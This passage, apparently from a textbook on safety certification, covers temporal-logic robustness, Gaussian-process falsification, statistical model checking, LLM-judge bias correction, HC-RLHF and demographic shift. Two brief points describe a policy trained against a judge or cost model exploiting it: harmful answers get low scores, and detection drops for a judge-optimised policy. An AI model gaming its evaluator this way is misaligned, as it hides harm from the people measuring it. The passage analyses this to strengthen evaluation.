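Every constraint so far limited an average or a rate, so a certified controller could still fail on some runs. Some requirements must hold on every run. For example, a drone's operator might require it to stay below 3 metres whenever its battery is below 30%, in any wind up to a stated speed. Robotics researchers write such requirements as logical formulas and check them on whole trajectories.

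### Turning logic into numbers

The battery example comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who turn each simple statement into a predicate, a number that is positive when the statement is true. "If the battery is low, fly low" means the same as "the battery is not low, or the drone flies low", so the two predicates are b − 0.3 and 3 − h, where b is the battery level and h is the altitude.

Simple rules then give a value φ for the whole requirement:

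| Logic | Value |
|---|---|
| A and B | min(A, B) |
| A or B | max(A, B) |
| not A | −A |

The smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are, and the larger is positive if at least one is. For the drone,

φ = max(b − 0.3, 3 − h).

When the drone's battery is at 25% and its altitude is 2.4 metres, the predicates are −0.05 and 0.6, so φ is 0.6 and the drone meets the requirement. At 3.2 metres with the same battery level, the predicates are −0.05 and −0.2, so φ is −0.05 and the drone violates the requirement.

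A positive φ means that the requirement holds, which is the opposite of the sign convention for g. Setting g = −φ converts between the two conventions and turns every minimum into a maximum. The capped version of the running example therefore used a maximum to express that both conditions must hold, while "and" is a minimum here.

Signal temporal logic extends these rules to requirements about time. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) explains that "always" takes the lowest value over a time window and "eventually" takes the highest. In one of the paper's examples, a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, so φ is 120 minus the top speed in that window. A run that peaks at 119.6 within the window scores about 0.4, even if the car passes 120 just after the window ends.

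The drone's requirement should hold at every moment, so φ for a flight is the lowest value of max(b − 0.3, 3 − h) over time. If we instead took the lowest value of each predicate first and then the maximum, a flight would pass only if the battery never ran low or the drone never exceeded 3 metres. A flight that climbs to 10 metres on a full battery and comes down before the battery runs low would fail this stricter test.

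An "if" requirement also holds when its condition never occurs. If every test flight ends with the battery above 30%, the drone passes at any altitude.

### Why errors do not grow

If the estimate of every predicate is within ε of its true value, the estimate of φ is also within ε of its true value, however many predicates the formula contains. This is because raising all the inputs of a minimum or maximum by ε raises the output by exactly ε, and raising any input never lowers the output. With ten predicates each off by up to 0.05, φ is off by at most 0.05, whereas their sum could be off by 0.5. If the errors differ in size, the error in φ is at most the largest of them.

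Putting each predicate's lower bound into the formula (or its upper bound, if the predicate is negated) gives a lower bound on φ, as in interval arithmetic.

The size of φ is harder to interpret, because the drone's formula compares a battery fraction with a height in metres. But multiplying a predicate by a positive number does not change the sign of φ, so the choice of units cannot change the verdict.

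### One Gaussian process per predicate

Ghosh and colleagues describe each environment by a list of simulator settings w, such as friction, wind or the starting position. W is the set of environments the controller must handle. The requirement is φ(w) > 0 for every w in W. W is usually infinite, so the developer has to infer what happens in most environments from simulations of a few.

They make this inference with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. Given the function's values at some points, the model supplies a mean m(w) and a standard deviation s(w) at every other point. The standard deviation is small near the simulated environments and larger far from them.

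The method, published in 2018, works as follows:

1. Draw the requirement as a parse tree, with predicates as leaves and min and max as inner nodes.
2. Simulate a few environments and record every predicate in each.
3. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each predicate.
4. For each predicate i, compute the lower bound l_i(w) = m_i(w) − √β s_i(w), where β sets the confidence level.
5. Pass these bounds through the tree to get a lower bound on φ(w).
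6. Simulate the environment where this combined bound is lowest, update the models and repeat from step 4.

If a simulation gives a negative φ, the developer has found a counterexample. If the lowest point of the combined bound is above zero, the controller counts as verified under this method.

Suppose only the wind varies and the drone's requirement applies at one fixed moment of the flight. At a wind speed of 6 m/s, the models estimate b − 0.3 as 0.05 ± 0.02 and 3 − h as −0.4 ± 0.3, which gives lower bounds of 0.03 and −0.7. The larger bound is positive, so this environment is safe. The drone is probably above 3 metres, but its battery is not low. At 9 m/s, the lower bounds are −0.02 and −0.3. Both are negative, so a violation is possible and the method would simulate 9 m/s before 6 m/s.

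The usual Gaussian processes assume a smooth function. Predicates often vary smoothly with the environment, but min and max put kinks in φ. A single Gaussian process for φ would be simpler, but modelling the predicates separately and using the tree to apply min and max avoids having to fit those kinks.

### The theorem and its main assumption

Ghosh and colleagues proved that if the lowest combined bound is above zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ the controller meets the requirement in every environment in W. The proof needs

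√β = ΣB_i + 4σ √(1 + ln(1/δ) + ΣI_i).

Here σ describes the noise in the measured predicates, and I_i is the amount of information the measurements so far give about predicate i. B_i is an upper limit on the predicate's norm, which measures how large the function is and how sharply it varies.

The user has to supply the B_i but cannot determine them by running a black-box simulator. Suppose a drone crashes only at wind speeds between 7.31 and 7.32 m/s. The predicate then has a narrow dip and therefore a large norm. A user who assumed a smoother function could get a verified controller without simulating any wind speed in that range, and could not detect the mistake from the simulation results.

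The error probability δ covers only the measurement noise, not the possibility that the B_i are wrong. Without noise, the second term of √β vanishes, and the conclusion is certain if the B_i are right.

A requirement about every environment differs from a limit on an average. A controller that fails in one environment in a million violates the requirement but could easily meet a 1% limit on the failure rate. In the running example, the new insulin controller had episodes in 60 of 2,000 runs, and any one of those runs disproves the claim that no environment leads to an episode. A claim about every environment has the advantage that, unlike a failure rate, it does not depend on how likely each environment is.

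*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) makes both kinds of claim about one controller. It proves that the controller stays feasible under its nominal model, whatever its neural network proposes. It also uses Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to derive limits on two averages over randomly drawn starting states: how often the controller applies the network's proposals, and how its cost compares with that of a conventional controller.

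### The 2018 experiments

Ghosh and colleagues first looked for the minimum of

max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65)

for w between 0 and 10. The minimum is about −0.06 and lies exactly at a kink. The function is negative on only 1.6% of the range, so a careless search would miss the violation. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, the search settled on the minimum after about 5 iterations in all 15 repeats. With one model of the whole formula, it needed more than 35 iterations and never got there in 5 of the 15 repeats. In one case that they plot, it settled on a point where the function is positive.

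In another test, a simulated car had to stop before an obstacle while its sensor misreported the obstacle's position at each of 100 time steps. With 250 simulations per repeat, the Gaussian process search found more counterexamples than random testing. The worst collision it found overshot the obstacle by 0.014 on average, compared with 0.007 for random testing.

The other experiments used controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with 200 simulations in each of 10 repeats. In one, a simulated arm called the reacher should either reach its target or avoid unnecessary rotation. Testing with separate models consistently found more counterexamples than testing with a single model, and random testing found none in three of the repeats. The worst violations were nearly the same, with a φ of −0.128 for separate models and −0.121 for a single model.

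The difference was larger for mountain car, where the car had to reach the goal quickly, or else stay near its starting point and keep its velocity within bounds:

φ = max(μ1, min(μ2, μ3)).

For a controller trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the worst violation averaged −0.54 with separate models, −0.39 with a single model and −0.04 with random testing. The single model found fewer counterexamples than random testing, but its worst one was more severe.

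These results are good evidence that modelling predicates separately helps a search. They do not test the theorem, because every experiment looked for counterexamples and none ended with a verified controller. Some of the predicates also may not be smooth. The distance to the obstacle is a minimum over 100 time steps, and the time a mountain car takes to reach its goal can jump when a slightly weaker engine makes the car swing back one more time.

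### Later search methods

*Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* (Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos, 2021) also fits a separate Gaussian process to each of several conditions joined by "and". It describes a further problem with using a single model, which arises when the conditions have different scales. If a speed must stay below 20 mph and an engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute, the speed predicate is in the tens and the engine predicate in the thousands, so their minimum reflects almost only the speed and hides how close the engine is to its limit. With 50 samples on a two-dimensional test function, the paper's method came within 0.4 of the true minimum on average, compared with 6.3 for a single model.

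*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) applies Gaussian processes to simulators of differing accuracy. Gaussian processes are now one approach among many. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for tools that search for violations. Eight tools took part in 2026, including ones based on decision trees, automata, reinforcement learning and a language model.

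Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also let a language model choose the simulations. The model receives the requirement, the names of the inputs (such as "throttle" and "brake"), and the results of earlier simulations. On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, it matched or beat the best tools from the 2025 competition. On six of them, it found a violation with its first simulation in every run, which a purely numerical search could do only by luck.

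The same study shows why an unsuccessful search for violations is not a certificate. On four requirements, the language model found no violation in any of its 10 runs of up to 100 simulations. Another tool found violations of all four in every run, after fewer than 50 simulations on average.

Some search tools estimate what they may have missed. *Part-X* (2023) computes the probability that undiscovered violations exist, so a tester can keep searching until it is low enough. According to Khandait and colleagues, it divides the environments into regions, models each with its own Gaussian process, and requires φ to be only locally continuous. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* gives a lower bound on the probability that a system meets its requirement.

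### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking gives a probability of this kind without modelling φ. The developer chooses a distribution over environments, samples environments from it, simulates each one and checks whether the trajectory meets the requirement. Each run either passes or fails, so the violation rate is an ordinary base variable, and all the minima and maxima are computed within the check on each run.

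The number of runs follows from the earlier bound for rare harms. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the violation rate is at most ε, a developer who accepts no violations needs N runs with (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, or

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With ε and δ both at 1%, this is 4.605/0.01005, or 459 runs after rounding up. Lowering ε to 0.1% at the same confidence raises the count to 4,603 runs. The count does not depend on the length of the formula or the number of uncertain settings, and no smoothness assumption is needed. In the sine and cosine test, 459 random points would all miss the violating 1.6% of the range less than once in 1,000 attempts.

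The 459-run test accepts no violations, so a controller with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, still fails it about 37% of the time. A test chosen in advance that allows up to two violations in 1,000 runs also meets the 1% error limit, and the same controller would pass it 92% of the time.

### SMC-ES

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combined statistical model checking with training. Its algorithm trains a neural network policy on a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. It uses an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that score better. It then tests the policy on fresh random scenarios. If a scenario leads to a violation, the algorithm adds that scenario to the training set and trains again. It stops when a test finds no violations or when it runs out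 of computing time.

The certificate guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a fraction ε of scenarios leads to a safety violation or a total reward below a stated minimum. Curcio and colleagues set both ε and δ to 1% and certified policies for a range of simulated robots.

On the hardest task, in which a humanoid has to run without falling, SMC-ES certified a minimum reward of 12,240. The best average reported for a competing algorithm was 11,888. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the certified minimum was 6,505, well below the best competing average of 10,133. These results are strong because comparing a minimum with an average puts SMC-ES at a disadvantage. SMC-ES also certified policies when sensors and motors had random errors of about 1%.

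Curcio and colleagues' certificate would still hold if the humanoid fell from 1 starting state in 100, so it is weaker than their claim that the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state.

They also tested 25 publicly available policies trained with standard algorithms, this time for safety alone, and only six passed. A policy failed if the test found even one violation, so some of the other 19 may still have violation rates below 1%.

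The algorithm may test many policies before one passes, but the proof accounts only for the final test. In practice, the certificates may have enough slack to make up for this. Curcio and colleagues mention well over 1,000 consecutive successful runs, and a policy that violates the 1% limit would pass 1,000 in a row with a probability below 0.005%. Even with 100 attempts, the total probability of error would stay below 0.5%.

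Training takes the most computation. Training the humanoid took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to roughly 11,000 hours on one. Standard algorithms took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, extended the approach to find the region of operating conditions in which a controller is safe. For a simulated quadrotor, this region was 224 times as large as one certified mathematically, and for a cart balancing a pole it was about 6 times as large. Part of the gain arises because a statistical test, unlike a mathematical proof, tolerates a small rate of violations inside the region. On physical hardware, their controllers consistently did better than established alternatives.

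### Conformal prediction for temporal logic

Conformal prediction, the basis of Conformal Policy Control in the previous section, gives a guarantee for the next run. Suppose a developer makes 99 calibration runs, computes φ for each and sorts the values. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its φ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls below the fifth-lowest calibration value with probability at most 5%. If that calibration value is positive, the next run meets the requirement with probability at least 95%.

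Like the guarantee of Conformal Policy Control, this one holds on average over data sets and does not limit the violation rate with high confidence. The fifth-lowest value can be positive even if 4 of the 99 runs violated the requirement, and the exact binomial bound at 99% confidence then allows a violation rate of up to 11%. Statistical model checking would need 90 runs without a violation to show with 99% confidence that the rate is at most 5%.

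Conformal prediction is particularly useful while a system is running. Partway through a flight, a monitor can predict the rest of the trajectory and compute φ for the prediction. If the monitor overestimated φ by more than 0.4 in only 4 of 99 calibration flights, it can subtract 0.4 from its current prediction. If it predicts a φ of 0.6, the true φ is then at least 0.2 with 95% probability.

A monitor can also calibrate the errors in the predicted positions and battery levels. Because min and max do not magnify errors, an error limit that holds for every predicate at every future moment also holds for φ. The monitor can then check a new requirement without recalibrating, but the limit is often looser because it must allow for errors at moments that have no effect on φ.

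*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) addresses systems that could follow any of several distinct courses, such as a car that could turn left or right at a junction. *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses conformal prediction to design controllers for groups of agents that must meet a shared requirement.

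## Base variables scored by another model

A simulator can record directly whether blood sugar fell too low, but a person or a model has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so developers often have another model score the answers. The scorer may be a classifier, a cost model trained to give more harmful answers higher numbers, or a language model prompted to act as a judge. The base variable is then the average of its scores.

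### What the interval covers

A confidence interval for this base variable gives a range for the judge's average score, not for the true rate of harm. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers 4% of the time and the limit is 3%. If the judge catches half of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones, it flags about 2.2% of all answers. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around 2.2%, which is below the limit even though the true rate is 4%.

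More data makes a false certificate more likely. With the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05, this chatbot passes about 23% of the time when tested on 500 answers and almost always when tested on 10,000.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 judged answers, 95% intervals computed from the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy where the two kinds of error cancelled.

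### HC-RLHF

The Seldonian algorithm HC-RLHF, from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, has a constraint whose base variables are scored by another model. The policy is a language model that chooses a response y to a prompt x.

People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. A reward model learns from the first set of comparisons and a cost model C from the second. Both use the Bradley–Terry formula, which for the cost model is

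Pr(y1 is more harmful than y2) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(x, y2) − C(x, y1))).

The constraint limits the average cost of the policy's responses:

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where τ is the highest average cost the user accepts.

HC-RLHF splits its prompts into the usual candidate data and safety data. Its search maximises the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, while keeping an inflated bound on the average cost below τ. The safety test uses a Student's t bound. With 4,000 responses and δ = 0.1, the margin is only about 2% of the scores' standard deviation.

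The printed algorithm omits τ from the safety test and compares the bound on the average cost with zero. This makes no difference when τ is 0, but with τ = −12, a model with an average cost of −1 could pass.

The experiments used the small language models Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. In the main test of the guarantee, HC-RLHF trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 data points, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none violated the constraint on a large held-out set. Even if the trials were independent, the true failure rate could again be as high as 9.5%, just below the 10% that δ allows.

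Another experiment trained LLaMA3.2-3B on 72,000 samples and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a similar constraint but no safety test. With one trial at each threshold, both met the constraint at τ = 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met it at −9 and −12.

The paper also had GPT-4o mini compare responses from the two methods. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for HC-RLHF.

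| Criterion | LLaMA3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, on safety-related prompts | 28 / 55 / 17 | 35 / 45 / 20 |
| Helpfulness, on 100 test prompts | 55 / 15 / 30 | 57 / 14 / 29 |
| Harmlessness, on 100 test prompts | 46 / 25 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |

These comparisons favour HC-RLHF, but they don't measure how often either model gives a harmful response.

### If the cost model is wrong

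HC-RLHF guarantees that, with probability at least about 1 − δ, it will not return a language model whose average cost score exceeds τ on prompts from the same distribution. The guarantee holds even if the cost model is wrong, because it covers only that model's scores. The held-out test used the same cost model, so its 30 successes could not have revealed an error in that model.

Even if a cost model ranks every pair of responses correctly, the meaning of τ is not fixed, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, but it would raise the average cost by 5 and could make a passing policy fail. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF drops these terms, so its training does not set the boundary between harmless and harmful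 at a cost of zero.

The average can also hide harm. If 95% of responses score −10 and 5% score +15, the average is −8.75, which meets a threshold of −7 even if the high-scoring responses are all dangerous.

Training makes errors in the cost model more serious because it rewards the policy for responses with low scores. Some of these responses will be harmless, but others will be harmful ones that the cost model scores too low. Using new prompts in the safety test does not reveal these errors, because the same cost model scores the responses.

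### Making the judge's errors base variables

A developer can correct for a judge's errors by measuring them. Let p be the true rate of harmful answers and q the rate at which the judge flags answers. Let s be the detection rate, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. (In this section, f is not the combining function.) The flags come from both kinds of answers, so

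q = s p + f (1 − p), and therefore p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its three inputs, q, s and f, are ordinary base variables. The developer estimates q from the judge's output alone, and s and f from answers that both the judge and people have labelled.

Suppose the intervals are 0.04 to 0.06 for q, 0.01 to 0.03 for f, and 0.85 to 0.95 for s. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.85 − 0.03), or about 0.061. This uses two different values of f, the problem with repeated variables described earlier. But p rises with q and falls with s, and it also falls with f as long as q is below s. The largest possible value is therefore

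(0.06 − 0.01) / (0.85 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0595.

If the limit is 6%, the policy passes under this bound and fails under the other. The calculation uses only one end of each interval, so the developer can compute three one-sided bounds, each with an error probability of δ/3.

Removing the denominator gives the same verdict. If s is above f, then p ≤ τ is equivalent to

q − τs − (1 − τ)f ≤ 0,

where τ is now the limit on the harm rate. Each variable appears once, and with τ = 0.06 the upper bound is 0.06 − 0.051 − 0.0094 = −0.0004.

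*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this linear form into a test that uses a bell-curve approximation instead of a box. The researchers claim a finite-sample guarantee on false certificates, but their theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow, so the test is quasi-Seldonian. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses, the test kept false certificates to about 5%.

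The approximation can fail when there are few human labels. In one case Feng and colleagues chose as an illustration, a classifier was wrong 41% of the time, above the limit of 30%. From 25 labelled tweets, they estimated a false-positive rate of 53% for the judge, which flagged only 45% of the classifier's outputs. The test certified the classifier, although the correction would have put its error rate at about −17%.

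### When the judge helps

The correction divides by s − f, so errors in q, s and f have a larger effect on the estimate as the judge gets worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. If the true harm rate is 3% and the developer knows q, s and f to within one percentage point, the upper bound on p is 5.3% for a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, and 23% for a judge with s = 0.4 and f = 0.3. If the intervals for s and f overlap, the denominator could be zero and the correction gives no upper bound.

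For rare harms, the judge's false-positive rate f matters most. An error in f changes the estimate (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in s, or about 32 times as much when p is 3%. To certify a harm rate of 0.1% with a judge whose false-positive rate is 2%, a developer might need to know f to within 0.05 percentage points, which would take about 300,000 human labels. Without a judge, the developer could certify the same limit with about 3,000 human labels if none of the labeled answers were harmful.

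Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge is worth using if the developer has a fixed number of human labels and unlimited judge scores. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answers, the corrected estimate is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot responses, was accurate enough to improve on the estimate from human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

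Feng and colleagues derived a similar condition for certification. By their formula, a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.02 does slightly worse than human labels alone at certifying a 6% limit for a policy with a harm rate of 3.4%. A random sample of 1,000 of this policy's answers would give human labelers only about 34 harmful ones, too few to measure s well.

### Error rates borrowed from another policy

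Measuring s and f once, on a large set of labelled answers from older policies, and reusing them assumes that both rates stay the same for the new policy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made a similar assumption within one study of scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, allowed for sampling error in both rates, and stated its assumption that they were the same for all pairs.

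The judge's error rates may differ between policies. Suppose a judge catches 90% of an old policy's harmful answers but only 50% of a new one's, with a false-positive rate of 2% for both. If the new policy's true harm rate is 6%, the judge flags 4.9% of its answers, and correcting that figure with the old policy's error rates gives an estimated harm rate of only 3.3%. The detection rate is particularly likely to be lower for a policy trained to satisfy the judge.

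Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it scores. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Its s − f (counting correct answers as positive) was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it estimated Gemma's accuracy as 33 points lower than Qwen's, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points lower. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points lower to 53 points higher.

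Checking that the judge's quality is similar for both policies does not fully solve the problem. On mathematics questions, the difference in s − f between the two models was small enough to be due to chance and their accuracies were almost equal, but the shared correction still put Gemma between 3 and 16 points behind.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) proved that when an estimate uses slightly wrong error rates, more data shrinks its variance toward zero but doesn't remove its bias. Their method estimates p, s and f together and restricts s and f to ranges computed from the human labels. On unsafe chatbot responses, it reduced mean squared error by about 9%. With few labels, the reduction was over 30% when the method treated answers separately according to the judge's confidence. The lower error comes with a small bias, so the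 method gives good estimates but doesn't certify that the policy meets the constraint.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the judge's error rates. People label a random sample of the policy's own answers, and the judge scores both these and a much larger set. Let Y be the human label and J the judge's, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Then

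p = E[J] + E[Y − J].

The developer estimates the first term from the large set and the second from the labelled sample. A bad judge makes the sum noisier but does not bias it, because the second term measures the judge's average error on this policy.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ, so that p = E[λJ] + E[Y − λJ]. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate is close to the average of the human labels. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

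The table shows the difference for a harm rate of 3.4% and a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.02. People label 2,000 random answers, and the judge alone scores another 18,000.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.41 | 2,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.42 | 1,900 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.37 | 2,400 |
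| PPI++ | 0.29 | 3,900 |

The formula fits the certification procedure well because it has two base variables, λJ and Y − λJ, and the combining function only adds them. Both have known ranges, so Gaffke's interval gives a strict guarantee if the developer fixes λ without using the safety data. However, the box adds the two errors. With the sample sizes in the table, its margin is about 0.72 points by the normal approximation, compared with 0.67 for human labels alone. With a million judge scores, the box's margin falls to about 0.57.

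Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested prediction-powered versions of nine common statistical tests in simulations. The prediction-powered tests kept false positives close to the nominal 5%, even when the judge had several biases at once. Tests on raw judge scores did not, and in one case with yes-or-no labels they gave false positives about 37% of the time, although the judge's agreement with people was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a value usually called "almost perfect". A judge can agree with people on most individual answers and still have a small systematic bias, which a test on enough data will detect as a difference.

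Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, chosen at random, and a judge whose squared correlation with the human labels is at least 0.4. A judge below 0.2 is not worth using. The judge in the table reaches 0.54. Developers must also tune the judge on other data, for the same reason they keep safety data separate.

Estimates remain less reliable when the labelled sample is small. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), with 5% of the questions labelled, 95% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time on one benchmark and 95% on another, though the 89% figure was uncertain enough to be consistent with the intended 95%. If the judge agrees with people on all 30 labelled answers, the usual formulas treat it as perfect. Under Gaffke's interval, the true harm rate could still be up to 9.5 percentage points above the judge's, at 95% confidence.

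The method also doesn't remove every error in practice. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval of 6 to 24 points narrowly excluded the true value.

HC-RLHF could use the same correction. People would label a random sample of the candidate's responses to the safety prompts. J would be 1 when the cost score is above a fixed cut-off. The constraint would then limit the rate of responses that people consider harmful. Errors in the cost model would widen the bound instead of invalidating it.

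## Certificates under shifted or corrupted data

Human labels can correct a judge's errors only if the labelled answers resemble those the policy will give in use. The other certificates similarly assume that the safety data come from the same distribution as the cases the policy will meet, and that the records are correct.

### Why a certificate does not transfer

A certificate limits an average over the population that produced the safety data. Suppose that 200 of the new insulin controller's 2,000 runs simulate children and 1,800 simulate adults. Episodes of low blood sugar occur in 24 of the children's runs (12%) and 36 of the adults' runs (2%), so the overall rate is 3%, as before. In a clinic where 40% of patients are children, the rate would be

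0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 2% = 6%.

The controller is the same and every run was recorded correctly, but the rate has doubled. Running more simulations with the old mix of patients would only narrow the interval around 3%.

### Reweighting for a known mix

Giguere calls this kind of change demographic shift. The mix of some attribute T, such as age group or race, changes between training and deployment, but the distribution of everything else within each group stays the same. With primes for the deployed population, and H and C for the outcome and the condition of a base variable, the deployed average is

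E[H′ | C′] = Σ E[H | C, T = t] Pr(T′ = t | C′), summing over groups t.

Multiplying and dividing each term by Pr(T = t | C) turns the sum into an average over the old data:

E[H′ | C′] = E[φ(T) H | C], where φ(t) = Pr(T′ = t | C′) / Pr(T = t | C).

This is importance sampling with groups in place of actions. In the example, which has no condition, each child's run has weight 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each adult's run has weight 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The weighted estimate is (24 × 4 + 36 × 2/3)/2,000, or 6%.

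When the constraint has a condition, each group's weight depends on its share of the runs that meet that condition. Suppose the constraint applies only to runs with a large meal, which make up half of the children's runs and a quarter of the adults'. Children then account for 18% of the large-meal runs in the simulations and 57% in the clinic, so their weight is about 3.1 instead of 4.

The weights widen the range of the outcomes. In the example without a condition, weighted outcomes lie between 0 and 4, so Hoeffding's margin at 97.5% confidence grows from 3 to 12 percentage points, and the upper bound on the clinic's rate is about 18%. A developer can do better by making each group's rate a base variable and entering the mix as constants:

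p_new = 0.4 p_child + 0.6 p_adult.

Splitting the 2.5% error probability equally between the two groups gives exact binomial upper bounds of 18.1% for children and 2.9% for adults. These imply an upper bound of about 9% on the clinic's rate.

Reweighting needs data on every group, similar to the coverage requirement in off-policy evaluation. Giguere also treats some shares in the old population as known, although users will usually estimate them. The error probability δ doesn't account for errors in those estimates, which he lists as a limitation.

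### A mix known only within ranges

A developer may know only that between 20% and 50% of the clinic's patients will be children. Giguere's method uses the highest upper bound across all the mixes the developer considers possible. His software searches for this maximum with a numerical optimiser. If the optimiser stops short of the true maximum, the bound is too low and the certificate may be false.

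Without a condition, no search is needed to find the worst case. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, point out that an overall rate is a linear function of a group's share. In their example, a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another, so the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share rises from 0 to 1. The worst case is therefore always at an end of the range. For the insulin controller, the worst case is a clinic with 50% children, where the estimated rate is 7% and the upper bound is about 10.5%. If the developer knows nothing about the mix, the upper bound is the one for children alone, 18.1%.

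For constraints with several base variables, Giguere computes a worst-case interval for each one and passes the intervals through the combining function. This can assume two different mixes at once. Suppose the current controller's episode rates are 14% for children and 4% for adults, which gives the familiar 5% overall. With perfect estimates and 20% to 50% children, p_new is at most 7% and p_cur is at least 6%, so the upper bound on g = p_new − 0.9 p_cur is

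0.07 − 0.9 × 0.06 = +0.016.

But p_new is 7% only if half the patients are children, and p_cur is 6% only if a fifth are. For any single mix with a share q of children,

g = q (0.12 − 0.9 × 0.14) + (1 − q)(0.02 − 0.9 × 0.04) = −0.006q − 0.016(1 − q),

which is always negative. The new controller meets the constraint in every possible clinic, and the developer can show this by applying the mix to the whole formula instead of to each rate.

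### Tests on student records

Giguere tested his algorithms with linear models on the student records that Thomas and colleagues had used. The models again predicted high grades under five definitions of fairness between men and women, but the mix of races could now change after training. A race with a share p of the original population could end up with any share from 0.7p to 0.7p + 0.3, so a race at 10% could fall to 7% or rise to 37%. For each model an algorithm returned, Giguere searched for the allowed mix that made the constraint function largest.

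Standard Seldonian algorithms met the constraints on the original population but violated them in more than 5% of trials after the shift. The version of the proposed algorithm with a Student's t bound returned models that stayed within the limits. The version with Hoeffding's inequality avoided violations only because it never returned a model.

The result for standard algorithms is convincing because frequent failures are enough to establish it. The evidence for the new guarantee is weaker because each estimate came from 25 trials, and observing no violations in 25 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

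Protection against shift reduced accuracy. In most experiments, the best linear model Giguere could find with full knowledge of the population was about five percentage points less accurate when it had to stay fair after the shift. His algorithm's models were even less accurate. He suspects the best models were too close to the limit to certify. Under predictive equality, the most accurate model had a g of about −0.0126 without shift and −0.0021 with it. Since the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, certifying the second model would take about 36 times as much data.

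Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) published the method as Shifty in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, set out to reproduce the experiments with the original code. They summarise the original paper's claim as a fairness guarantee without loss of performance, given enough training data. In the dissertation's experiments, more data could close the gap to the best model that stays fair after the shift, but it could not recover the five points lost to the stricter requirement itself.

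### A limit on how far the distribution can move

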